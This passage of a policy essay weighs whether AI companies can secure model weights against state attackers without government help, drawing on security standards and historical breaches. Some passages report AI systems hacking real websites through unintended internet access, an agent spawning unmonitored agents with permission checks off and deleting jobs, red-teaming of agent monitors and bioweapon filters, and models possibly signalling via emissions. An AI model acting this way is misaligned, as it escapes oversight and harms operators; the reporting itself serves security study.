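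### Criminal penalties

A government can threaten employees with prison, which deters betrayal mainly among those who intend to stay in the country. Before contractors' staff handle the government's classified encryption equipment, they are briefed on the criminal penalties for disclosing what they learn. A company can make its staff sign secrecy agreements, but it can only dismiss or sue someone who breaks them. In the private scheme of Thiergart and colleagues, the agreements range from an ordinary confidentiality contract to rules about foreign contacts, travel and later employment.

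Only a government can impose criminal penalties for stealing secrets. AI companies already benefit from these penalties, because stealing trade secrets is a crime whether or not the government has classified them. By Thiergart's account, a former Google employee left with more than 500 documents on chip design. Prosecutors charged the employee with trade secret theft, and they didn't need a security partnership with Google to do so.

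If the government classified a company's secrets, people could face prison for disclosing them carelessly, or in conversations where prosecutors would struggle to prove trade secret theft. That would help most with algorithmic secrets, which people can carry in their heads. It would do little against a hacker working from abroad or an engineer who has already left for good.

### Secure rooms and encryption

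Computers give off faint radio signals and draw varying amounts of power, and a skilled eavesdropper can sometimes use either to work out what they are doing. Planting a hidden microphone is simpler. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) lists a bug in an OpenAI meeting room among the cases that had drawn Silicon Valley's attention to spying.

The defenses in the draft SL5 standard come from the rules for SCIFs, the secure rooms where the US government handles classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with sound insulation and radio shielding, and special power equipment hides changes in electricity use. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and wireless devices are banned. The racks holding the weights need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power.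 Thiergart and colleagues also want this shielding in case an advanced model learns to send messages by varying its own emissions.

Most of the specifications are public, so a company could hire a builder to follow them, but it could not obtain government approval on its own initiative. In the draft, the company's security chief or site manager certifies the building instead, and the authors ask whether this gives meaningful assurance. An outside auditor could at least make the inspection independent. A government inspector might also know how foreign intelligence services had entered other secure buildings, which a private auditor may not know.

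Companies face a firmer legal barrier when encrypting data between sites. The NSA certifies Type 1 encryption devices, which only the government and its contractors can use. Under the draft SL5 standard, a company would use at least two commercial devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. If each device had a 10 percent chance of an exploitable flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1 percent. But two devices that rely on the same mathematics could fail together. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the commercial equipment is good enough.

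The NSA's lead in this field may also have shrunk. In December 2026, according to VandeHei, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, but the companies found them without its help.

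### Chips and suppliers

An attacker who can alter a chip during manufacture can build in a backdoor that bypasses every other defense. A company with enough money and skilled staff can look for such changes by X-raying samples, analyzing their materials and running electrical tests. It can also check that security features work as the manufacturer promised, and write security requirements into contracts with suppliers and their subcontractors.

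The government can provide intelligence about which suppliers are compromised. It also has the Trusted Foundry program, which private companies can use only for government contract work. Thiergart and colleagues say this program could help with "some components", but they don't call it essential. Nevo goes further, proposing a national map of AI supply chains, including shipping routes, along with lists of trusted suppliers and perhaps a reserve of critical parts like the country's oil reserve. Only the government can release the protections against tampering that it has so far kept to itself, and Nevo asks agencies to do so.

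For many of the hardware defenses, however, the AI company depends more on chip manufacturers than on the government. The draft calls for chips that keep data hidden from the computer they sit in, encrypt traffic between one another and refuse unauthorized code. Manufacturers have to design these features into the silicon, which takes years. A large customer can press for them, and a government can press harder or pay, but neither can add them to existing chips. In 2025 Thiergart didn't think there was time to move the supply chain to the United States, and wanted other controls to compensate for the risk.

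### Attacks by friendly hackers

Companies already hire people to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. Nevo wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to test strategically important AI systems this way every quarter. The agencies would use software flaws unknown to the manufacturer, physical break-ins and deception, and would start some tests with an employee's credentials. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

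The legal limits on hired testers, which the former Anthropic security employee stressed, mainly protect suppliers and staff who have not agreed to take part. A company can consent to attacks on its own systems, so much of the state's advantage in testing is knowledge. A top intelligence service has tools and experience that no commercial tester can match. But it may not want to use its best tools, because each secret method it shows a company becomes more likely to leak or to prompt a repair that makes the method useless for spying. A company could therefore pass a government test without facing everything a top state attacker would try.

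Existing government tests mostly measure what AI models can do, not whether someone could steal them. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott, describes a June 2026 order that requires the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency capable of red-teaming the top models, but this also concerns the models themselves rather than their protection from theft.

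Private testing is improving. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, reports that an automated system attacked the filters that stop people from using Claude to make biological weapons, and matched or beat the best human attack on them in all 24 comparisons. The system took one or two days, while the public competitions that produced the human attacks had run for weeks or months. This suggests that AI could make private red-teaming much cheaper, but it provides little evidence on whether AI could imitate a state breaking into a data center.

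### Armed protection

A government has legal powers and military force that a company lacks. RAND's list of attacks includes armed break-ins and military takeovers. Private guards can stop trespassers and delay a small armed group, but they can't defeat soldiers or deter a government by threatening war.

For a data center on American soil, that advantage only modestly strengthens the case for a special partnership. The armed forces would respond to a foreign military attack on any American company, whether or not it had an agreement with them. Covert sabotage is a more plausible danger, since a few people might damage a site's power supply without revealing who sent them. A standing arrangement could bring help faster in that case. It would matter even more for data centers abroad, where American forces may have no right to act.

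Key employees could also become targets. A company can hire bodyguards, but it can't investigate a foreign intelligence service's threats against an engineer's family overseas. Nevo suggests clear procedures for telling the government about threats and suspicious approaches, and special protection in the future for people who could single-handedly undermine security.

### Research that no single company would fund

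Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend less on security than would be best for the country. First, they bear only part of the damage from a breach. For example, if a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. Neither reason is a legal barrier or a lack of expertise.

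Public money could still make a large difference. Nevo wants the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help develop chips that resist physical attack and software tools that non-specialists can use to prove code correct. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes hardware-enforced protection for weights in places where existing confidential computing isn't secure enough, such as sensitive national security sites. Every frontier company can benefit from such hardware once someone has developed it, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

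Companies could share the cost among themselves. The SL5 Task Force is already an example of cooperation without a government in charge. Its technical group has about 100 people, including engineers from frontier companies and government security specialists. A law requiring every company to contribute would also work. Public funding is therefore not strictly necessary, but it is useful and may be faster. Speed matters because AI may automate AI research before companies reach SL5, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns.

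The most expensive item in Nevo's plan is a set of secure data centers that the government would own and run with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. They would cost tens of billions of dollars and be built after a feasibility study and small pilot sites. Nevo thinks that a highly secure AI data center is "unlikely to happen without US government support". This is a forecast about who will pay for and organize the work, and it doesn't show that a company could not build one.

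### How many of the measures need a government

Three of the 43 controls in the draft SL5 standard mention something that only a government can provide. These controls concern vetting, the Trusted Foundry program and the NSA's encryption devices. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need the state for vetting, but present the other two only as possible improvements. About ten more controls depend on chip manufacturers.

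That leaves roughly 30 that a company could carry out with its own staff and ordinary contractors, such as limiting how fast data can leave, requiring two people to approve sensitive operations, and keeping an inventory of suppliers. Five of these deal with malicious material hidden in training data and other inputs. A company could follow those five too, but Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detection fails against sophisticated attackers. Government involvement alone wouldn't solve that problem.

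The count probably makes companies look more self-sufficient than they are, because it covers only measures that were designed for companies to adopt without a government and that take a long time to prepare. It includes no control for armed protection or for tests by state hackers. The controls also differ in importance. Several of those that a company could carry out alone rely on vetting, because only people in the highest vetting tier may enter the secure areas unescorted, and one of them must take part in any sensitive operation on the weights. If a foreign service can place someone in that tier, the other controls become weaker too.

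Nevo's plan has the opposite bias because it is a program for the government. Even so, companies could carry out more than half of its measures if they had the money and the will.

| Who could carry it out | Nevo's measures |
|---|---|
| Companies, alone or together (8) | Auditing software; rewriting insecure code; proving software correct; hardware research; access controls and monitoring; a feasibility study for a secure data center; pilot sites; full-scale secure data centers |
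| Companies in part (2) | Mapping the supply chain; reducing its risks |
| Only with the state's powers or secrets (5) | Releasing withheld protections against tampering; changing the law on staff screening; government responses to threats against staff; test attacks by state agencies; counterintelligence and classified warnings |

Some of these placements are debatable. A company can audit its own software, for instance, but the NSA may have better techniques. The five measures in the last row support the middle claim, that companies need powers or knowledge only a state has. They don't support the strong claim, because the state could provide all five to a company that remained private.

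### What companies can use instead

Hiring former intelligence officers is the quickest way to acquire some of the state's knowledge. According to Constantin's summary of a November 2026 *Financial Times* investigation, OpenAI hired from the CIA, and Anthropic recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former NSA director sits on its board. An Anthropic advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA.

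Former intelligence officers know how spies recruit employees and what a planted applicant looks like. This is a real threat, since Anthropic told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. But former officers can't search their old agency's files or order a wiretap, and they must keep the secrets they learned there. Their knowledge of foreign methods also goes out of date. They can improve a company's vetting, but they can't supply the information that private vetting lacks.

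Companies can also get some threat intelligence from private sources. Security firms compare attacks across many customers, and others study public records for links between businesses and foreign governments. AI companies can also gather their own intelligence, because attackers use their models. Anthropic reports "coordinated, sophisticated efforts" to misuse its systems for espionage. It wants AI to be investigating such cases with little or no human help by January 2027, starting with possible cyberattacks. These investigations could reveal a foreign operation that no agency had noticed, but they would miss attackers who used another company's model or ran their own. They also can't reveal a plan that exists only in a foreign intelligence service's messages.

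Anthropic's "moonshot" research is the most direct private attempt to develop extreme security. In April 2026 the company began two projects, one on isolated research environments and one on verifying a model's output. A month later it postponed the first stage to put more effort into ordinary security improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

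By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much they reduced productivity. It had also listed the necessary controls, started putting them in place, and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". But it had not focused on the physical security those environments would need. The other project produced a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. This could help expose sabotage, such as a secret swap of one model for another, but it would not stop a thief from copying the weights or reveal a backdoor planted during training.

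Companies can also try to prove mathematically that their software is free of certain flaws. Nevo wants DARPA to make such proofs practical for organizations without specialists, but a company could hire specialists or develop the tools itself.

A proof can rule out a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but only under its stated assumptions. According to Nevo, a leading AI company can have billions of lines of code, so it would have to choose which parts to prove first. Correct software will also still let an authorized engineer copy the weights, even if that engineer works for a foreign intelligence service.

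## How well are the leading companies protected now, and what does the shortfall prove?

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its story in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

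An assessor without inside access can rate a company too low by missing defenses it keeps private, or too high by missing its weaknesses. Anthropic's reply is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact rating, but not to think the true level is higher.

Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has examined the defenses of both companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and far short of what they would need against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about AI's risks and what they spend on security. She said they "could do a lot more" and should be required to (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

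Neither official said in these remarks that the companies had done all they could alone. Rosen wanted them to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Companies could do all of this themselves, though it might slow the development of new models. According to Mehta, Rosen also thought companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and government expertise, which makes government help useful but not necessary.

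### What Anthropic says about its own defenses

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report supports Rosen's broad conclusion. According to a security blog's summary of the report's appendix on protecting weights (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), Anthropic aims its defenses at cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that combine several software flaws unknown to the manufacturer. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar for stopping them.

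Anthropic's statements about its own security deserve weight because they go against its commercial interest. Its statements about its rivals deserve less, because it can't inspect their defenses and its own shortfall looks better if they share it.

The appendix lists ten controls, including a cap on how fast data can leave, approval by two people before anyone accesses the weights, a ban on unapproved software, and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic needed no state powers for any of the ten. RAND doesn't ask for hardware limits on outgoing data until SL4, so Anthropic may be ahead of SL3 in some respects and behind it in others. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't tell how complete those controls are or what obstacles remain.

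The same defenses protect Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for internal use. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi thought the theft of Model 2 would be "extremely bad" and criticized Anthropic for leaving states out of scope.

Anthropic had already narrowed its security standard once. Its ASL-3 standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3, originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Until then, the standard had required protection against an engineer with no special skills who was being blackmailed by a foreign intelligence service, and against a highly skilled employee stealing for a competitor.

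This change may help explain the December rating. RAND's SL3 covers insiders with few resources but real access to the weights, and some of them would count as sophisticated or state-compromised under Anthropic's footnote. Anthropic could therefore fully meet its own standard and still fall short of RAND's.

Anthropic called the revision minor, but made it in the same month that it activated ASL-3. The timing suggests that Anthropic either could not meet the earlier wording by then or did not think doing so was worth the effort. The company had already been paying attention to insiders. In October 2024, it published plans for ASL-3 in 17 areas of security, including fake model weights as bait for intruders, sweeps for listening devices, and tests in which hired attackers would act as insiders. It wrote that many of the measures were already in place.

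A company without access to intelligence files might be unable to deal with state-compromised insiders on its own. But that doesn't explain why Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders with no state behind them. Two-person approval and close monitoring work against both kinds of insider, and a company can tighten these controls without government help.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

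The other companies have published less about the extent of their defenses. OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and separated private meeting rooms from public ones, according to Constantin. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Such barriers make it harder to plant a microphone or overhear a secret, but they do little against a hacker working from abroad.

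Google DeepMind can draw on Google's long experience with security. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought it might have the best defenses of any AI lab, but he also reported that it rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. That rating is more than two years old, and Google may have improved a great deal since. The December ratings covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they don't show whether a company with Google's resources is doing better.

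### Thefts and break-ins that became public

The best-documented theft from a frontier company is the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets. According to the US indictment, Ding spent about a year copying material from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work.

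Ding took documents about chips and the data-center systems that train models, not model weights. His method needed no special tools, and closer monitoring of uploads might have caught him. An intelligence agency might have learned sooner about his dealings with Chinese companies, and a warning could have helped. But Google had other chances to stop him.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors at companies that label Anthropic's training data exploited a flaw in a shared platform and obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April 2026, contained it within 90 minutes, and found that nobody had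 taken model weights. The fast response is reassuring, but Anthropic didn't discover the breach itself.

In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting program, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Companies run such programs to find holes before an enemy does, and breaking into a company is not the same as reaching its model weights. Still, the break-in took only three people, while RAND describes an ordinary state operation as having about 100.

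Anthropic has also lost track of its own AI systems. During one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three of those cases, according to thezvi. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old records after an incident at OpenAI. In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and Anthropic's automated monitoring covered none of them. Anthropic found out because one agent deleted many other jobs, a conspicuous act that a spy copying files would have avoided.

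These cases are a biased sample, because the most skilled thieves try to leave no trace. They are more useful for identifying the kinds of weakness these companies have, such as flaws in a supplier's platform, outdated settings and accounts that nobody monitors. A company can fix all of these with its own staff.

Some rivals copy a model's abilities without breaking in. They use distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. Anthropic says seven labs based in China, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have attempted this since February, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic's defenses include having a smaller model paraphrase some of the text that its best model produces while working, so that imitators learn less from it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects that as it blocks distillation, stealing the weights will become more attractive.

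Attackers are also getting stronger. Those using AI to run attacks now range from state services to lone individuals, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). CyberScoop describes one automated workflow that produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month. In another case, attackers went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. RAND drew up its attacker categories in 2024, when finding new flaws required scarce experts. If criminals can now find them easily, a company that treats attacks using new flaws as out of scope is excluding attacks by criminals as well as by states.

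### Cannot, will not, or not yet

The companies' weak security has three possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Explanation | What we would expect to find | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Companies cannot do better | They have taken the private measures available and top state attackers still get in | Powers or knowledge that only a state has |
| They will not pay | They leave known measures undone because of the expense or the delay to research | Binding rules or public money |
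| They have not had time | They are putting the measures in place, and their security is improving | An earlier start, or a slower pace of AI development |

More than one explanation can be true of the same company. An engineer may have had too little time because managers assigned too few people to the work, in which case the shortage of time was partly a shortage of money.

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be around SL3. RAND expected companies to need help from the national security community at SL5, but did not say that SL4 would require the government. The companies' present weakness is therefore not good evidence that they need the state, though people who say they do often cite it. A company that hasn't reached SL4 hasn't tested whether it can reach SL5 on its own.

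The December rating is only weak evidence about whether the companies could reach SL5. Suppose that if SL5 were beyond them, there would be an 80 percent chance of finding them near SL3, because they haven't come close to trying for SL5. If SL5 were within their reach but expensive, the chance might also be 80 percent, for the same reason. If the rating is equally likely in both cases, it doesn't change the odds that they could reach SL5. These figures are invented, and someone who thinks the companies have been trying hard would choose different ones, but would need evidence of that effort beyond the rating itself.

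Anthropic says that no developer can stop sophisticated insiders and states. The failure of several rich companies is weaker evidence than it might seem that the task is too hard for any company, because their failures have common causes and don't count as separate attempts. The companies compete with one another, so each has a reason not to slow its research for the sake of security, and they have all had the same few years to work on it. We would learn more from a single company that had made an all-out effort and failed.

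Neuberger's comment is the most direct evidence that the companies have been unwilling to pay for better security. If she is right that they could do a lot more, they have not reached their limit. She also thinks the law should make them do it, so she evidently doubts that they will choose to. Her view supports regulation and counts against treating their current weakness as proof that they can't keep state attackers out. She knows how states attack from her time at the NSA. But "a lot more" may fall well short of SL5, so someone can agree with her and still think companies will eventually need the government.

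One test of Anthropic's defenses also suggests that a lack of expertise was not the main problem. A staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to thezvi, the tester found several new weaknesses, but none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic has since repaired some of the new ones. The test concerned misbehaving AI, not foreign spies, so it is only indirect evidence. Still, a company that knows its worst weaknesses and hasn't fixed them lacks time, money or a good enough solution, and an intelligence agency would not provide any of these by finding more weaknesses.

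The argument that companies have lacked time is strongest for the most demanding security measures. Secure chips take years to design, and companies keep adding computers from suppliers whose security varies. Anthropic expects attackers to improve faster than defenses mature, so a company could work steadily on security and still fall behind.

Anthropic has also yet to complete its "moonshot" security projects, which it plans to finish by the time AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, according to thezvi. No one knows when that will be, but an internal test gives a rough indication. It measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, up from 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that scored about 85 percent could replace its research staff entirely, and AI could double the pace of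 progress well before a model reaches that score. If models improve faster than the security projects advance, Anthropic will have to slow down or miss its target.

Lack of time is a weaker excuse for gaps at SL3. RAND published its levels in 2024, and Anthropic had recommended two-person approval in 2023. By December 2026, the companies had had more than two years to put in place measures against criminals and ordinary insiders. Some measures may have taken longer than expected, especially while the companies were growing so fast. But most needed neither new science nor the government's permission, so it is more likely that the companies gave them low priority.

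### Would a full private effort still fall short?

Those who think companies need the state can accept all this and still argue that a company that did everything in its power would fall short of SL5. RAND's judgment suggests this, and no amount of spending would give a company the state's legal powers. This argument is better than the one from present weakness because it concerns what companies lack the power to do, so it would be just as strong if both companies had reached SL4 last year.

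A company's inability to keep out top state attackers without government help might also explain some of its low spending on security. Suppose such an attacker has a 90 percent chance of stealing the weights. Expensive private measures alone would cut that to 70 percent, and government vetting and warnings alone would cut it to 80 percent, but the two together would cut it to 15 percent. A company that couldn't get the government's help might reasonably decide that the private measures weren't worth the money. Because its spending would achieve little without the state, it would hold back and look unwilling to pay.

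That could explain why companies haven't built isolated data centers or shielded rooms, which matter mainly against states. But it can't explain gaps at SL3, because monitoring uploads, closing forgotten accounts and limiting access to the weights are useful against every kind of thief, whether or not the government ever helps.

Governments also have a practical reason to start preparing a partnership with companies now, before the companies have done everything they can alone. If new laws, clearances and arrangements for sharing intelligence take years to set up, a government that starts only when a company reaches SL4 may be too late. This doesn't show that the companies are weak now because they lack a partnership, and it isn't a reason for them to put off the measures they can take themselves.

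A law of the kind Neuberger favors would help settle the dispute. If every frontier company had to reach SL4, none could still blame competitors for its low spending on security. If state hackers then got in through planted employees or compromised suppliers, that would be much better evidence that companies can't keep them out alone than a rating near SL3 is. A break-in through an unpatched server would show that the company could still do more on its own.

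## Have governments or private firms kept top state attackers out before?

Government help could be necessary but not enough. Foreign intelligence services have stolen secrets from organizations that already had vetted staff, armed guards and the threat of prison for leakers. Skeptics cite those thefts as evidence that governments couldn't protect AI models either. How right they are depends on who attacked, what defenses the attackers faced, and whether private firms have done any better.

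### The Manhattan Project

The US government has rarely guarded anything as closely as the atomic bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the program employed about 130,000 people at its peak. In total, roughly half a million people worked on it before the war ended. Few of them knew what they were making, and the announcement of the Hiroshima bombing astonished the American public.

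It did not surprise Soviet intelligence, which had at least four sources at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. *The fourth atomic spy*, by laboratory historians Carr and McGehee (2021), describes the four, all insiders with ordinary jobs on the project. Klaus Fuchs was a physicist who knew as much as anyone about the more advanced of the two bomb designs. Theodore Hall was a 19-year-old physicist, David Greenglass a machinist and Oscar Seborer an Army technician who worked on firing circuits. Fuchs and Greenglass passed material to a courier, so that scientists and Soviet diplomats, whom American security officers were watching, never had to meet.

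Security officers at Los Alamos listened to phone calls and read mail, but they caught "not one spy", according to *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015). American codebreakers deciphered Soviet messages that pointed to Fuchs, and he confessed in 1950, more than five years after arriving at Los Alamos. An informant exposed Seborer to the FBI in 1955, after Seborer had moved to the Soviet Union. Historians confirmed Seborer's role only in 2019.

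Spies in the Manhattan Project escaped detection even though investigators were looking for leaks. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) summarizes the project's official history, which records more than 1,500 leak investigations, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. Investigators traced some alarming sermons about uranium-235 in southern churches to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. They evidently followed up loose talk thoroughly, but were much less successful against people who hid what they were doing.

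The Soviet Union was an ally at the time, which may have made spying for it easier to justify. The project may have done better against its wartime enemies. In a comment on Wellerstein's essay, the writer Howard Morland said he was not aware that Germany or Japan had learned anything about the bomb from spies. But we can't credit the project's defenses for that without knowing how hard those countries tried.

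Secrecy failed, but it also delayed the Soviet bomb somewhat. Wellerstein points out that most of the work of building a bomb is producing the uranium or plutonium, and that Soviet scientists redid the stolen work because they did not entirely trust it. Generals such as Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saw secrecy as a way to make a rival's bomb slower and more expensive to build. The first Soviet test came in 1949, four years after the American one. Someone who steals algorithmic secrets, like someone who steals a bomb design, still has much of the work to do. Stolen weights are ready to use, so the same degree of secrecy at an AI company would delay a rival less.

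### Personnel records and hacking tools

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) stored files from federal background checks, which cover applicants' debts, drug use, mental health and foreign contacts. Hackers whom investigators widely linked to the Chinese government stole files on 21.5 million people, along with 4.2 million personnel records. About 3.6 million people were in both groups, so the theft affected 22.1 million people in total, according to ABC7 News' *22 Million Affected by OPM Hack, Officials Say*.

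Krebs on Security (2016) used a congressional report to set out the timeline of the breach at the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM). In March 2014, a federal cybersecurity team warned OPM that data was leaving its network. OPM watched the intruder for two months and expelled him in late May. But on May 7 a second hacker had logged in with a background-check contractor's credentials and installed a backdoor. OPM did not notice this intruder until April 15, 2015, 343 days after that login. By then the hackers had stolen the background files, the personnel records and 5.6 million people's fingerprints.

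The stolen login would have been of little use if OPM had followed long-standing federal rules and required a second proof of identity for remote access. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) called the theft preventable and found that OPM's leaders had ignored repeated recommendations from the agency's inspector general. Partisanship may have affected the report's judgments, since the committee's Republican chairman released it during a Democratic administration, but the missing login check is a matter of fact.

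OPM's failure shows that a government agency can neglect security for the same reasons as a company. But OPM was a personnel office with old computers, so its failure doesn't show that a foreign service could enter a well-run classified facility. The theft may also have damaged the vetting system. An intelligence source asked Krebs on Security whether hackers who could read the files for so long might also have altered them to grant clearances to their own recruits, and Krebs had not heard a good answer.

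The NSA is a harder test, because it specializes in breaking into computers and knows how others would attack it. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools. Most of the first batch dated from 2013 or earlier, so the thief may have had them for years before the public found out. One tool released in April 2017 exploited a flaw in Windows. North Korean hackers used it that May in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals, and Russian hackers used it in June in NotPetya, which was even more destructive.

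The public still doesn't know who took the tools or how, so the theft can't be counted as a proven success for a top state attacker. While looking for the source, investigators found that Harold Martin, a contractor with a high-level clearance, had taken home about 50 terabytes of data over two decades. Martin went to prison for keeping secret documents, but prosecutors never charged him with passing anything on. He took 25 times as much data as the two terabytes Dean assumed for a frontier model's weights. A large file slows a thief who has to copy it over a network much more than one who can carry storage devices out of the building.

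### Senator Warner's statement about an AI model

In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner gave skeptics a more recent example at a public Senate Banking Committee hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026). Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems, "not in weeks but in hours". His source, he said, was General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

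An unnamed US official later gave a milder account, which Finley (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had been testing the systems together. The model identified some flaws within hours, but the official said this did not mean it had been able to exploit them that quickly. The NSA declined to comment.

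Shashank Joshi, the defense editor of *The Economist*, quoted Warner's statement in an article that helped it spread. Joshi then warned against taking it literally, because the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. Warner told the story to argue that the government should test advanced models before their release, according to International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

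The official's milder account is more likely to be right, because Warner was repeating a private conversation and blurred a technical distinction that the official drew. Neither account shows that an outsider could have done the same, since the testers had permission and may have started inside networks that a foreign service would first have to reach. Even so, flaws that a model can find in hours are a problem for a defense that relies mainly on isolation, because one planted employee could let the attacker in.

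The test also reversed the usual partnership, because a company was helping intelligence agencies find their weaknesses. Private defenders have made similar gains. Mozilla patched 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. But attackers may soon have the same advantage. Finley reported that more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

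### Contractors under government protection

Unlike those cases, defense contracting closely resembles a partnership in which a private company keeps its own secrets with a government's help. Defense contractors hold facility clearances, employ cleared staff and follow federal security rules.

China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter. Jeffrey Ladish, the former Anthropic security employee who argued in 2024 that SL5 would take government intervention, put the cost of the aircraft's intellectual property at more than $50 billion. The hackers targeted the less secure companies among the many that worked on the aircraft, then used that access to reach others. An AI company has a similarly long chain of chipmakers, cloud providers and data contractors, and security clearances for the company alone would leave most of that chain unprotected.

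*The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2009 that the thieves had copied several terabytes of design data but could not reach the most sensitive material, which was kept on computers with no internet connection. If that account is right, the partnership failed to protect the program as a whole but may have protected its most valuable part. An AI company would find it harder to keep its model weights offline, because they are both its most valuable file and the product it serves to customers.

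### Google, Microsoft and the trading firms

Google is the most hopeful private example. In January 2010 it announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property. They had used a flaw in Microsoft's web browser that Microsoft had known about for months but not fixed. Google responded by rebuilding its internal systems so that access depends on who the user is and whether their device is secure, rather than on whether they are on the office network. It later required employees to log in with physical security keys, and said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017.

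However, a top state service got at Google's data after the first rebuilding began. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA and its British counterpart had been tapping the private cables between Google's data centers. Google had not yet encrypted all of that traffic and hurried to finish. Linwei Ding later copied its chip secrets from a work laptop. Google has greatly improved its defenses against remote intruders, but it has not shown that it can block every route a state might take.

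Microsoft had similar resources and did worse. In May 2023, Chinese hackers began forging logins with a stolen digital key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and should have retired. They read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. About a month later, the State Department discovered the theft because it had paid for more detailed activity logs and written its own alert. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft could not determine how or when the hackers got the key.

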